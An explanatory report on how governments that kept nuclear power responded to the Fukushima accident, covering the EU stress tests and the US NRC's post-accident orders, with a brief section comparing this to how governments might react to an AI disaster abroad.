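# How countries that kept nuclear power responded to Fukushima, and whether an AI disaster abroad would be met the same way

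## What happened at Fukushima, and which countries kept nuclear power?

The Fukushima Daiichi accident began on 11 March 2011, when a tsunami flooded a nuclear power station on Japan's north-eastern coast. Three reactors melted down, in the worst accident at a nuclear plant since Chernobyl in 1986. A few governments elsewhere responded by giving up nuclear power or dropping plans to build it. Most countries that already had reactors inspected them, ordered improvements and kept them running. These responses are evidence of how governments react to a technological disaster abroad, and how they might react to one caused by artificial intelligence (AI).

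### The accident

About 180 experts from 42 countries worked on *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets international nuclear safety standards. Its account starts at 14:46, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast. Three of the plant's six reactors were running, and all three shut down automatically. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the systems that remove the heat mostly need electricity. The earthquake had cut the supply from the grid, so the plant's emergency diesel generators started up. The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes later, and the seawalls, built for a wave of 5.5 metres, held it back. Ten minutes later, another wave reached 14 to 15 metres and left only one of the plant's 13 diesel generators working. The fuel in Units 1, 2 and 3 overheated and melted, hydrogen exploded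 in three reactor buildings, and radioactive material escaped into the air and the sea.

The government began evacuating people within 2 km of the plant that evening and had widened the zone to 20 km a day later. More than 100,000 people left their homes, according to the IAEA. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's survey *Impacts of the Fukushima Daiichi Accident on Nuclear Development Policies* (2017) puts the number above 150,000 and notes that some people died during the evacuation. The earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,000. Radiation did far less harm. The UN Information Service (2021) reported that in March 2021 the UN's scientific committee on radiation said there was no documented damage to the health of Fukushima residents directly attributable to radiation. Doctors screening the population did find many thyroid cancers, but the committee attributed these to the sensitivity of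 the ultrasound examinations, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. Plant workers received higher doses, and 174 of about 23,000 emergency workers exceeded the original emergency limit. The committee expected some extra cancer risk among the most exposed workers, but too little to be detectable in the statistics.

### Design basis and loss of power

A plant's design basis is the set of events, such as a flood of a given height, that the law requires it to withstand. Anything worse is "beyond design basis". Fukushima's designers relied mainly on historical records of earthquakes and recent tsunamis in Japan. Japanese scientists did not think a magnitude 9.0 earthquake was credible off that stretch of coast, although earthquakes of that size had struck similar places around the Pacific, including Chile in 1960 and Alaska in 1964. Japanese rules did not require the plant's owner,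 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to reassess the design basis as knowledge improved.

Before the accident, TEPCO ran trial calculations with a newer earthquake model, which a Japanese government research body had proposed in 2002, and got flood levels close to those of March 2011. It was still studying the matter when the tsunami hit, and had built no extra protection. The IAEA attributes this to a belief, shared by operators, regulators and the government, that Japanese plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was "simply unthinkable".

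The other weak point was electricity. A plant is in "station blackout" when it loses all its alternating current, both from the grid and from its own generators. Batteries then run the instruments and controls until somebody restores the supply. Fukushima's batteries could last eight hours if they stayed dry; plants elsewhere in the world can withstand a blackout for between 4 and 72 hours. But the flood also disabled the batteries in Units 1, 2 and 4 within about a quarter of an hour, and the operators had no written procedure for losing all power at once. In the control room shared by Units 1 and 2, they could no longer read the water level in the reactors. Nuclear engineers rely on "defence in depth", several layers of protection that are supposed to fail independently, but the flood disabled three of them together.

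Neither weakness was unique to Japan. Every plant has a design basis derived from limited records and can cope without power for only a limited time. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told a Senate hearing that March that 93% of US reactors had batteries for only four hours. *Safety reviews, not shutdowns, are ordered in the wake of Fukushima* (Physics Today, 2011) reports his testimony and the reply from Bill Borchardt of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said that existing American requirements, such as hardened vents and better-placed batteries, would have helped the Fukushima operators regain control. That disagreement could only be settled plant by plant, which is one reason so many governments ordered safety reviews.

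### Who left, who stayed

Nearly every country with nuclear power reviewed its plants after Fukushima. In *After the Shock* (2011), Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, listed the governments that had promised to re-evaluate their plants within two months of the accident: Canada, China, India, Russia, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United States and all 14 EU countries with nuclear power, including Germany. The countries differed in what they did after the reviews.

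In a review-and-resume response, a government checks the safety of its own installations, may pause some activity during the check, and then continues the programme. In a phase-out, a government decides to close its existing reactors on a schedule and build no more. The table shows countries' positions in early 2017.

| Response | Countries | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exit or cancelled plans | Germany, Switzerland, Italy | Germany closed eight reactors and set the end of 2022 as the limit for the other nine. Switzerland cancelled its replacement reactors and proposed to close the existing five as they aged. Italian voters rejected a return to nuclear power. |
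| Review-and-resume | EU members that stayed, including France, Finland, Spain and the United Kingdom (then a member); the United States; China; South Korea; India; Russia; Canada | Governments or regulators checked the plants and ordered or planned upgrades. The reviews closed no reactors. China also stopped approving new projects for a time. |
| Country of the accident | Japan | The whole fleet stopped. A new regulator had cleared five reactors to restart by late 2016. |

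The reviews in the middle row varied widely in depth, and the European, American and Chinese ones were the largest. In Canada, the regulator's staff inspected the plants straight after the accident, and a task force then spent months studying events worse than the designers had planned for. It reported in October 2011 that the plants could withstand all credible external events, but still made 13 recommendations. India's prime minister assigned the review to the Nuclear Power Corporation of India, which runs the reactors. It concluded that "adequate provisions exist" but accepted that some sites needed stronger defences against extreme events. The government kept its target of up to 65 gigawatts (GW) by 2032, from about 5 GW in 2015. Local people were less satisfied, and demonstrations at the new Kudankulam plant lasted 18 months.

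South Korea's inspectors found no problems in the country's reactors, but the government still planned about $1 billion of upgrades over five years, mainly to protect against earthquakes and tsunamis. It also set up a new nuclear regulator under the president's office. Russia ordered an urgent review of its construction projects at home and abroad, announced that it would spend $530 million on backup power and water supplies, and continued with its strategy of building more than 20 new reactors.

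Belgium and Taiwan don't fit neatly into the table. Belgium had passed a phase-out law in 2003, but before the accident its government planned to let the three oldest reactors run for ten more years. It put that plan on hold after Fukushima. Then, worried about electricity shortages, it granted the extra ten years to one reactor in 2012 and to the other two by the end of 2015. Taiwan's regulator found no safety concerns in the country's six operating reactors, and a European peer review confirmed that they were safe, but opponents of nuclear power were not reassured. The government still planned to retire all six at the age of 40, and it mothballed a newly finished reactor.

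Japan is a separate case because its government had to deal with a ruined plant, displaced towns and a discredited regulator as well as decide whether to keep nuclear power. Its reactors went offline one after another for scheduled maintenance and stayed off, and from September 2013 none was running. By the end of 2015, utilities had applied to restart 26 of them under much stricter rules. The government kept nuclear power in its long-term plans but lowered its 2030 target to 20–22% of electricity, from about half in the 2010 plan.

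Countries still planning their first reactors could change their plans more easily, and several did. Kuwait abandoned plans for four reactors, and Thailand twice postponed its first reactor by three years. The United Arab Emirates, Belarus and Turkey continued with their plans.

### The Nuclear Energy Agency's count

In its 2017 survey, the NEA concluded that policy had not changed in most countries with nuclear power. Most countries already committed to the technology stayed committed, and those with phase-out plans sped them up. The NEA names Japan, Taiwan and some countries in Western Europe as exceptions.

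The agency's committee approved the project in October 2012 for the following two years, then extended it to cover about six years after the accident because a few important countries were still undecided. Two current and former staff members drafted the report from news articles, press releases and government data. They reviewed countries one by one. For a more quantitative check, they also compared successive editions of the "Red Book", a regular NEA and IAEA publication that projects each country's nuclear capacity decades ahead. If Fukushima had changed a country's plans, the projections from before and after March 2011 should differ.

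The 2009 edition projected between 511 and 782 GW of nuclear capacity worldwide in 2035, and the 2016 edition projected between 418 and 683 GW. The NEA is reluctant to blame the accident for the drop. The earlier figures came from a period of high hopes for a "nuclear renaissance", and the financial crisis, cheap American gas, weak demand for electricity and the growth of renewables also lowered projections. In the Americas, the NEA found no change in policy or projections that it could attribute to Fukushima. Worldwide, construction began on 33 reactors in the six years after the accident, and 38 were connected to the grid.

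The survey doesn't count the countries or define what counts as a change, and its "unchanged" label can cover substantial changes. South Korea said after its inspections that its energy plan would stand, but the next plan cut nuclear power's intended share of generating capacity from 40% to 29%. France kept its reactors, but in 2015 it passed a law capping nuclear capacity at the existing level, after a debate that the NEA thinks the accident influenced. Press releases are also better evidence of what governments intend than of how fast they act. The NEA has an interest in the subject too, since its mission includes helping its members maintain and develop nuclear power.

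The broad finding is still hard to dispute, because governments shut down reactors publicly. An earlier count by the World Energy Council, an international energy body, was similar. Its *Fukushima has had limited impact on the global nuclear outlook* (2012) found no significant retreat from nuclear power outside Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Japan, though it did find delays in many national programmes.

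In 2011, Hibbs correctly predicted that most nuclear countries would carry on, but thought the political effects would depend on the accident's cause. If it was a freak natural event, governments could limit their response to better protection against such events. If investigators found that TEPCO had failed to heed warnings, the political damage to the industry worldwide would be considerable. The IAEA's findings about the trial calculations and the unchallenged belief in safety come close to the second case, which makes it more striking that the NEA found few changes in policy. Timing probably explains part of this, because Germany and Italy had decided by the summer of 2011, and most other governments had declared their intentions, well before the main investigations were complete.

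### The same question about AI

If an AI disaster in one country killed many people or caused a vital service to collapse, other governments might stop the same kind of work at home, or review it and carry on. They might even speed up if they saw that a rival had been set back.

Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the business of training them. A halt is a government order to stop a whole activity, with no set date for restarting. A pause ends when a review does, but it can become a halt. Germany took its seven oldest reactors offline in March 2011 for a three-month review, and before the three months were up, the cabinet decided that they would never restart. China imposed an approval freeze, which suspended new permits but let operating plants keep running, and later lifted it.

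People who hope that governments will act in time often speak of a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable AI event that might persuade governments to act before a worse one. Fukushima was roughly that for every nuclear country except Japan, but the comparison is loose in at least one respect. The United States had 23 reactors of the same basic design as the wrecked ones, but they were separate machines, each with an operator and a regulator in the country. A frontier model trained in one country may already be in use in dozens of others when it causes a disaster, and their governments would have to decide what to do about the same system that had failed.

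## What did the European stress tests examine, and what did they change?

On 24 and 25 March 2011, two weeks after the tsunami, the leaders of the EU countries asked for safety reviews, which they called "stress tests", of every nuclear plant in the Union. In a stress test, engineers assume an event more severe than the plant was designed for and work out how much the plant could withstand before its fuel fails or large amounts of radioactivity escape. National regulators identified hundreds of improvements to make, and none of them concluded that a reactor had to close.

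### How the tests ran

The leaders gave the work to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and to the European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), which brings the national regulators together. The two bodies agreed on a specification for the tests in late May. The Commission's *Interim report on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests")* (2011) described three phases. Operators had to begin assessing their own plants by 1 June 2011 and hand in final reports by 31 October. National regulators checked that work and wrote national reports by 31 December. Experts from across Europe reviewed the national reports between January and April 2012.

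Countries took part voluntarily, because nuclear safety is legally a national responsibility. All 14 EU countries with working reactors joined. Lithuania, which was dismantling its plant, also took part, as did the EU's neighbours Switzerland and Ukraine.

The peer review was the new part of the stress tests. The Stress Test Peer Review Board, made up of the senior officials who ran the review, described the process in its *Peer review report* (2012). More than 70 reviewers from 24 countries read the national reports and sent in over 2,000 written questions. In February they met in Luxembourg for two weeks, where each country's regulators presented their results and took more questions. In March, teams of eight visited every country for three or four days and toured one plant in each. Reviewers could not assess their own country. The regulator under review could comment on the draft, but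 the visiting team decided the final text.

The reviews were done quickly, and the Board admitted that reviewers could get only a "snapshot" of whether plants met their existing requirements. A visit of a few days to one plant covered little of a country like France, which had more than a third of the EU's reactors. By the autumn the reviewers had visited 23 sites, while the EU had 58 sites with working reactors. The European Commission's *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012) came out on 4 October, three months after the summit for which the Commission had promised its final report.

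### One plant without power

The testers examined three topics: natural hazards, the loss of safety systems, and the management of a severe accident. For the loss of safety systems, they assumed that the plant had lost power or cooling water, regardless of the cause or how likely it was. They also assumed that nobody could repair the supply and that no mobile equipment was available, and then calculated how long the plant could withstand the loss.

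For a large pressurised water reactor running at full power, testers first assumed the loss of the grid connection. Diesel generators or gas turbines would then start up, usually with enough fuel on site for three to eight days. Testers next assumed that these failed too, which would leave the plant in station blackout with only its batteries. The batteries were typically designed to last one to three hours, though tests at some plants suggested six to nine. If the staff did nothing, the fuel would start to overheat after one to four hours.

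The tester then asks what the staff could do in that time. Pumps with their own diesel engines could keep the fuel intact for more than 72 hours by feeding water to the steam generators, which draw heat out of the reactor. Adding pumps from the fire-fighting system could extend that to eight or ten days. So the reactor has either a few hours or more than a week, depending on whether the crew can start the right pumps and find enough water. Regulators use the term "cliff edge" for a point at which a plant's condition suddenly gets much worse. They wanted operators to find each cliff edge and then move it further away.

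The Board's figures varied a great deal between designs. They assume a station blackout in which the staff take no countermeasures.

| Reactor or fuel store | Time available |
|---|---|
| Some boiling water reactors | 30–40 minutes until the fuel overheats |
| Large pressurised water reactor at power | 1–4 hours |
| Pressurised water reactor, open for refuelling a few days after shutdown | 1–3 hours |
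| Small pressurised water reactor | About 10 hours |
| Advanced gas-cooled reactor (a British design) | More than 10 hours |
| Storage pool holding all the fuel from a reactor | 7–9 hours until the water no longer covers the fuel |

Commission officials identified the reactors with 30 to 40 minutes as Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden, according to extracts from the Commission's technical working document printed in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Core cooling at these reactors depends on electric pumps, so it stops if the power fails. The estimate uses cautious assumptions, and the real time may be longer. Even so, the Commission recommended that every plant be able to go for more than an hour without human intervention.

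Some of the problems were mundane. Certain valves move to a "safe" position when they lose power, and that position can block the cooling water's path. Staff could turn many valves by hand, but electric turnstiles might keep them from reaching the room. The original designers of most sites with several reactors had not considered an accident at more than one reactor at once, as happened at Fukushima.

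### Floods, earthquakes and melted fuel

On natural hazards, the testers first checked whether each design basis was high enough. Almost all the countries used the usual benchmark, the worst earthquake or flood expected in 10,000 years. For floods, France instead extrapolated to a 1,000-year flood and added a margin, arguing that for most sites nobody could calculate a 10,000-year level with enough confidence. The reviewers recommended that France compare its method with those of other countries.

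The stress tests then examined how far a flood or earthquake could exceed the design basis before a plant could no longer withstand it. For floods, ENSREG had asked operators to raise the assumed water level step by step, note what failed at each step, and look for ways to prevent it. Only a few countries did this. Many replied that a flood above the design basis was too unlikely to consider. For earthquakes, nearly half the countries asserted that there was a safety margin without properly calculating it.

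The Board thought the short timetable might explain some of these gaps, and it accepted that geography rules out a higher flood at some sites, but it still recommended that the other countries carry out the assessment. These gaps were the most serious weakness in the tests, because dismissing a higher flood as too improbable repeats the reasoning that left Fukushima exposed.

For severe accident management, the testers assumed that the fuel had already melted and asked whether the staff could keep the radioactive material inside the building. They checked for ways to lower the pressure in the reactor, remove hydrogen before it exploded, cool the molten fuel, and release steam through filters before the building burst. They also checked whether the staff had written guidelines and a second control room in case they had to leave the main one. Most plants had guidelines only for an accident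 at full power, and few had any for a reactor that was shut down or for accidents at several reactors at once. No country examined what would happen if fuel melted in a storage pool.

### Improvements almost everywhere, closures nowhere

In October 2012 the European Commission concluded that practically every plant needed safety improvements. Ten reactors had no on-site instruments to measure earthquakes. Seven countries already had mobile equipment, such as diesel generators, for a total loss of power, and most of the others planned to buy it. In many instances, operators had still not carried out protective measures the industry had agreed on after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. The Stress Test Peer Review Board had already complained that some timetables seemed to unnecessarily delay fixing known weaknesses in severe accident management.

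Rosemberg (2012) gave more of the totals in *Nuclear safety upgrade needed 'nearly everywhere' in Europe*, a report for the news agency AFP. Thirty-two reactors had no system for safely lowering the pressure in an accident, and the operators of 54 had not used modern standards to calculate the earthquake risk. Rosemberg also wrote that 81 "sites" kept emergency equipment in unprotected places, but that must mean reactors, since the EU had only 58 sites. The AFP figure for reactors without earthquake instruments was 121, compared with the Commission's ten, because it included reactors whose instruments needed improvement.

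National regulators found no technical reason to shut down any plant. The Commission reported their conclusion and said it had no power to make such a judgement itself. Each regulator had therefore in effect cleared the plants it already licensed, though foreign experts had reviewed its reasoning. The regulators also reported that the plants complied with their licences. This was reassuring about maintenance and supervision, but it could not show whether the licence requirements were strict enough.

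Sources differ on how many reactors the tests covered. The Commission usually gave 132, the number operating in the EU in October 2012. In a footnote it added 13 EU reactors that had gone out of service since the tests began, 15 reactors in Ukraine and 5 in Switzerland, for a total of 165. Some of the AFP percentages fit a base of 145, the 132 plus the 13. The trade press gave other totals for the same 17 countries. World Nuclear News counted 147 reactors in *Stress tests on the home straight*, and Nuclear Engineering International wrote of 140 plants.

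The Commission estimated that the improvements would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor, and between €10 billion and €25 billion for all 132. Even the lower total averages about €76 million per reactor, well above the €30 million minimum, so the Commission presumably expected few reactors to need only the cheapest upgrades. It took its figures from the French regulator and wanted the national action plans to confirm them. France was asking its operator for unusually demanding upgrades, so the estimate may be too high for countries that asked for less.

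### What the critics said

Two days before the Commission published its results, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament attacked them, using leaked drafts. In the group's press release, *Nuclear stress tests* (2012), its co-president, Rebecca Harms, called the exercise a charade that officials had arranged to cause "as little stress to the nuclear industry as possible". She said that it left out ageing equipment, terrorist attacks and human error, and that the Commission should have recommended closing unsafe or old reactors.

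She was largely right about ageing. The testers looked at how a plant would respond to an extreme event, and did not search for worn or defective parts. In the summer of 2012, inspectors at Doel 3 in Belgium found signs of flaws in the reactor vessel's steel, which no stress test would have revealed. The Commission cited Doel as proof that operators must keep checking the condition of their plants, and asked regulators to pay more attention to ageing in future reviews, though all the participating countries already re-examined their plants at least every ten years.

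A separate group of security experts from the member states examined terrorism and finished in May 2012. They compared countries' general methods of protection and did not assess individual plants. The stress tests partly overlapped with this work, because a crashed airliner could cut off power and cooling just as a flood could. But the Commission conceded that neither exercise had answered all the questions about aircraft crashes.

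The stress tests only partly covered human error. They examined emergency procedures, training and staffing, but not whether managers ignored warnings or regulators were too close to the companies they supervised, even though the Commission itself blamed the underestimation of the tsunami mostly on "human, systemic and organisational factors".

Harms also predicted that the cost of the upgrades would keep old reactors running for longer, because investors would pay only if they had enough years left to earn the money back. A bill of up to €200 million gives the owner of a reactor near the end of its licence a reason either to close early or to ask for an extension.

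Other critics wanted the tests to cover evacuation and emergency planning outside the plants. Each of 47 EU nuclear plants, with 111 reactors between them, had more than 100,000 people living within 30 km. Emergency planning was outside the reviewers' mandate, so the Commission started a separate study. At a public meeting in January 2012, some participants questioned the independence of the process because it began with operators assessing themselves.

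ENSREG and the Commission defended the tests and the peer review as "a rigorous review" in a joint statement, which trade agency NucNet reported in *Final stress test report highlights four main areas for improvement*. They had published all the national reports in English, and they promised further site visits. The Commission later described the tests as an example of transparency. This defence is partly fair, because outsiders could see which country had skipped the flood calculation and which had no filtered vents. But it does not answer the objection that nobody at European level could make a country act. The Commission could only "invite" governments to carry out the recommendations, and each national regulator decided what to order.

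### Two national reviews: Britain and France

The United Kingdom and France used the same European specification but drew different lessons from the accident. Within days, the British government asked Mike Weightman, the chief inspector of nuclear installations, to review what the accident meant for the country's plants. He reported in May 2011 and again that autumn. He saw no reason to curtail their operation, though he made 38 recommendations.

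*Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) compares British, German and Japanese policy. According to the paper, the British review treated Fukushima as a one-off event that struck a plant with inadequate safety specifications and was extremely unlikely in northern Europe. The government made fairly minor changes to regulation and continued with its plans for new reactors.

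When the stress test results came out, a British government spokesperson said that they showed "no significant weaknesses". But according to extracts in Nuclear Engineering International, the Commission's staff thought that Britain's guidelines for severe accidents still needed work to match international standards, and noted that most of its gas-cooled stations had no backup control room. Hydrogen explosions are not among the hazards of gas-cooled reactors, which made up nearly all of the British fleet, so Rosemberg's report that ten British plants lacked devices to remove hydrogen was a weaker criticism than it looked.

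The French regulator, the ASN, likewise saw no need for immediate closures. But it required stronger protection against extreme events as a condition of keeping the reactors running, and ordered the operator to create a "hardened core" at each plant. This is a small set of emergency equipment that should survive an earthquake or flood well beyond what the plant was designed to withstand, even if everything around it fails. It typically has its own power source, fuel, pumps, water supply and instruments, along with trained staff and procedures.

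The idea addresses the uncertainty that made the flood calculations unreliable. Nobody can be sure how high the worst flood will be, and rebuilding a whole plant for a much higher one would be very expensive. Protecting the few things that stop the fuel from melting is more practical. The regulator still has to choose how strong that protection must be, and in April 2012 countries had not yet decided.

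The Stress Test Peer Review Board wrote that over a third of European plants had "adopted" the hardened core philosophy. The French fleet probably accounted for much of that share, and most of the equipment was still only planned. Six months later, the European Commission found only four countries operating fully independent safety systems in well-protected buildings, and a fifth considering them.

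### The action plans and the 2014 directive

Every participating country had to publish a national action plan by the end of 2012, with a date for each improvement. The British plan drew heavily on work already under way, according to *Fukushima lessons learned* (2012) by the country's Office for Nuclear Regulation. In April 2013 the regulators met in Brussels to review one another's plans, and ENSREG (2013) reported that 64 experts took part. The Commission wanted countries to complete the vast majority of the improvements by 2015.

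At a second meeting in April 2015, many countries had carried out their national plans or expected to finish by 2016. In Britain, ONR (2014) had reported progress by the companies that ran the power reactors. But Greenpeace read the same national plans and found that several countries had still not carried out crucial measures against earthquakes, floods and hydrogen explosions, or fitted proper filters and valves to limit a radioactive release.

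The last items took much longer. ENSREG lists final reports from France in December 2020 and Finland in March 2021. The Czech Republic and Bulgaria were still updating their plans in the winter of 2021–22 and did not issue final reports until October 2023, eight years after the target and more than twelve after the accident. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in January 2020, has no final report on the list, and its last listed update is from December 2017. These dates probably reflect the slowest projects more than most of the work, since operators could buy a mobile generator in months, while a new filtered vent or protected building takes years to design and build.

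The Commission also used the stress tests to argue for stronger European law. The EU's 2009 Nuclear Safety Directive set out general principles but no technical standards. Twelve countries had missed the July 2011 deadline for writing it into national law, and the Commission had begun legal proceedings against them. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2013) describes a public consultation that drew 134 responses. Three-quarters of respondents wanted tougher legislation, but the nuclear industry was divided. The Commission preferred to combine stronger principles with harmonised safety criteria across the EU.

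The member states adopted a revised directive in July 2014 and had until August 2017 to put it into national law. Under its common objective, operators should prevent accidents and, if one happens, avoid any early or large release of radioactivity. New plants must meet that objective in full. For existing plants, it is a reference point for improvements that are "reasonably practicable", and regulators have considerable room to decide what that means. Operators must reassess each plant at least every ten years. The directive also strengthened the rules on regulators' independence and public information. It did not set detailed technical limits or give the Commission the power to inspect or close reactors.

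The most direct legacy of the stress tests is a requirement that the countries review one another's plants on a chosen subject at least every six years. ENSREG calls these *Topical Peer Reviews*. The first began in 2017 and covered ageing, which critics had wanted the stress tests to include. The reviews continue, and Spain's nuclear regulator, the CSN, announced in *El Plenario de ENSREG acuerda que la próxima revisión entre homólogos* (2026) that the next one will examine how plants learn from operating experience.

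## What did the US task force recommend, and how much became binding?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began by asking six of its staff whether its own requirements were strict enough, whereas the European stress tests began with the plants. The six, called the Near-Term Task Force, made twelve recommendations in their report of 12 July 2011. By March 2012 the NRC had ordered every plant to add emergency equipment. It never adopted the task force's broader proposal to change how it regulates unlikely disasters. In 2019 it also dropped a plan to make plants protect the new equipment against floods and earthquakes as severe as the latest estimates.

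### No imminent risk, but a patchwork of rules

Five commissioners, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, set the NRC's policy, and a large professional staff drafts the rules and inspects the plants. On 23 March 2011, twelve days after the tsunami, the chairman, Gregory Jaczko, issued a memorandum setting up a two-phase review. A small group would take about 90 days to find out whether anything needed immediate action, and a longer study would follow as more became known about the accident.

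Charles Miller led the small task force, whose members had more than 135 years of combined regulatory experience. They worked independently of the industry, and the commissioners excused them from the usual public consultation and outside expert review because the work was urgent. They spent more than 100 hours interviewing colleagues, and some of them went with inspectors to two plants. Much of the information from Fukushima was still missing or unreliable, so they concentrated on weaknesses clearly linked to the accident. They also wanted to avoid repeating the NRC's mistake after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, when it ordered some general improvements that it later withdrew after finding they had little safety benefit.

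Miller, Cubbage and colleagues (2011) concluded in *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* that a similar sequence of events was unlikely in the United States, and that plants already had some means of limiting the damage. They therefore judged that continued operation and licensing posed no "imminent risk to public health and safety". Six people could not have checked this judgement plant by plant for a fleet of more than 100 reactors in under four months.

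The task force also called the NRC's requirements, which had been built up piece by piece over decades, a "patchwork". Detailed rules covered the design basis, and separate rules covered a few worse events, such as station blackout, large fires and explosions. For much of the rest, the NRC relied on voluntary industry programmes, including guidelines on what staff should do once fuel has started to melt. Plant owners and NRC inspectors took some of these rules and programmes more seriously than others. When inspectors looked at the voluntary guidelines in spring 2011, they found that plants were applying them inconsistently.

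The task force wanted to group the scattered requirements for severe events into a new category, which it called "extended design-basis" requirements. Voluntary programmes could help plants meet these requirements but could not replace them.

This proposal had a legal purpose. Under the NRC's backfit rule, the agency can impose a new requirement on an existing plant regardless of cost if the requirement is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public. Otherwise, the agency generally has to show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. The benefit of preventing very rare accidents tends to look small in that calculation, which multiplies the harm by a tiny probability. The task force therefore recommended that the commissioners redefine adequate protection. They had done so after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they ordered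 new security measures in response to new information about possible attacks, without evidence of an immediate threat to any plant. On this view, a reactor could be safe enough to keep running and still need stronger protection over the next few years.

### How the commissioners received it

Two commissioners, Kristine Svinicki and William Magwood, voted on 19 July, a week after the report came out. They voted mainly on how the agency should study the recommendations, as George Apostolakis and William Ostendorff did later that month, and neither voted on the recommendations themselves. Jaczko voted last, on 9 August, and objected that his colleagues had accepted the finding of no imminent risk "without the need for further scrutiny, debate, or discussion", while every recommendation for closing a safety gap apparently needed more analysis.

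The statements in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2011) largely support the complaint. Magwood called the reassuring passage perhaps the most important in the report and said the review "verifies" that there were no imminent threats at American plants. Ostendorff wrote that the passage anchored his views. Svinicki said she lacked a sufficient basis to accept or reject the recommendations, because they came from only six people and the rest of the staff had not evaluated them. The reassurance came from the same six people, but she treated it as settled and as a reason the agency had time for a fuller review. Jaczko wanted the commissioners to challenge that finding as hard as the rest, even if they ended up agreeing with it.

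His colleagues had reasons for wanting more work. The task force had consulted neither the companies that would have to carry out the changes nor the NRC's independent advisory committee of reactor experts. Some of its proposals were legally novel. Its members had told the commissioners that they lacked the data and medical expertise to judge whether to change policy on the iodine tablets that protect people's thyroids. Svinicki also wanted a comparison of American and Japanese rules, since the NRC could hardly tell what to fix without knowing whether American rules shared the weaknesses of Japan's.

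Apostolakis wrote that there was growing evidence that Fukushima's designers had misused the historical record, even though people kept calling the tsunami "unthinkable". If so, he argued, the accident was not extremely improbable, and the NRC should put some of its effort into checking that existing design bases were correct before extending them.

Ostendorff disliked the word "patchwork" and told his colleagues, "I do not believe that our existing regulatory framework is broken." He listed six areas that deserved attention soon, including flood protection and station blackout, but proposed postponing the new framework, arguing that it would take years and distract the agency from quicker improvements. When he asked the task force whether rejecting the framework would change its other recommendations, it said yes. He concluded that the staff should reassess those recommendations on the assumption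 that the current system worked well. Jaczko feared that this would mean starting again.

Jaczko had asked for decisions on all twelve recommendations within about 90 days and wanted the whole programme finished by 2016. The commissioners came closer to that schedule than his statement suggested they would. On 19 August they told the staff to consult widely and come back with options. Staff proposed a list of urgent actions on 9 September, and the commissioners gave directions on it on 18 October, 98 days after the task force reported. In December they approved a ranking of the recommendations in three tiers, with the actions that would bring the greatest safety benefit soonest at the top. The extra study caused little delay, at least for equipment.

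### New reactors at Vogtle

The commissioners disagreed again on 9 February 2012, when they voted four to one to license two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first the NRC had approved for construction since 1978. Jaczko voted against, saying, "I cannot support issuing this license as if Fukushima had never happened." He wanted the licence to require the owner to make all the changes arising from Fukushima before the reactors started up.

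The majority replied that the NRC could impose new requirements on Vogtle after licensing it, as it could on any other plant. They also had some reason for confidence in the design. Vogtle's new reactors are AP1000s, which use gravity and natural circulation to cool the fuel for 72 hours without AC power, so a blackout like Fukushima's would threaten them less quickly than it would threaten most operating plants.

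The NRC issued orders on emergency equipment to all its power reactor licensees 32 days after the vote, which supports the majority's argument that no special condition was needed. But Jaczko's condition would also have covered changes that the agency had not yet settled, and it would have given the owner a strong reason to finish them, since the reactors could not have earned money until then. The licence also shows how little the accident interrupted American approvals, which were never frozen. Cheap gas and high building costs later did more than safety reviews to limit the country's plans for new reactors.

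### Orders, letters and guidance

The NRC used different regulatory tools for different recommendations. An order changes the licences of the companies that receive it. A rule applies to all companies, including future applicants, but usually takes years to write. A company must answer a formal request for information, which may lead to a change in its licence. Guidance describes one acceptable way to meet a requirement, but a plant can choose another.

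On 12 March 2012, a year and a day after the accident, the NRC issued three orders and a set of formal requests. The table shows what happened to the main recommendations after that.

| Recommendation | What the NRC did | How much became binding |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the patchwork with a coherent framework (1) | Put it off in 2011 and closed it in 2014 without creating the new category | None |
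| Re-evaluate flood and earthquake hazards, and upgrade plants where necessary (2) | Required every plant to inspect its defences and recalculate its hazards | The studies, but upgrades only case by case |
| Prepare for a long station blackout (4) | Ordered emergency equipment and plans in 2012, and turned the order into a general rule in 2019 | Most |
| Fit reliable hardened vents to reactors like Fukushima's (5) | Ordered vents in 2012 and set stricter requirements in 2013 | The vents, but not filters |
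| Improve water supply and gauges for fuel pools (7) | Ordered water-level gauges in 2012, and covered pool cooling in the order on emergency equipment | Most |
| Strengthen and combine emergency procedures (8) | Proposed a rule in 2015 and removed much of it in 2019 | Little beyond training |
| Plan for long blackouts and for accidents at several reactors at once (9) | Asked plants about staffing and communications, and left most of the detail to guidance | Part |

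Four other recommendations (3, 6, 10 and 11) were for longer study of subjects such as hydrogen, fires started by earthquakes, and public education. The last (12) was for NRC inspectors to pay more attention to defence in depth.

The evidence for re-evaluating flood risks came partly from American plants. Jaczko described one whose owner had recalculated the worst flood the plant could face and found that it needed more protection. The NRC had noticed the problem only because the owner happened to apply for a licence change, which triggered a review.

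A hardened vent is a strong pipe that lets the crew release steam and gas from the containment, the structure around the reactor, before the pressure breaks it. The task force recommended one at every reactor with a Mark I or Mark II containment, two related designs that were both used at Fukushima. The industry had previously installed vents under a voluntary programme, and five of the eight American reactors with Mark II containments had none. The NRC's 2013 order required vents that would still work after fuel had melted. The NRC's staff also recommended filters, already fitted in several European countries, to trap radioactive particles in the escaping gas. The commissioners declined to order them, and in 2015 they stopped work on a rule on the subject.

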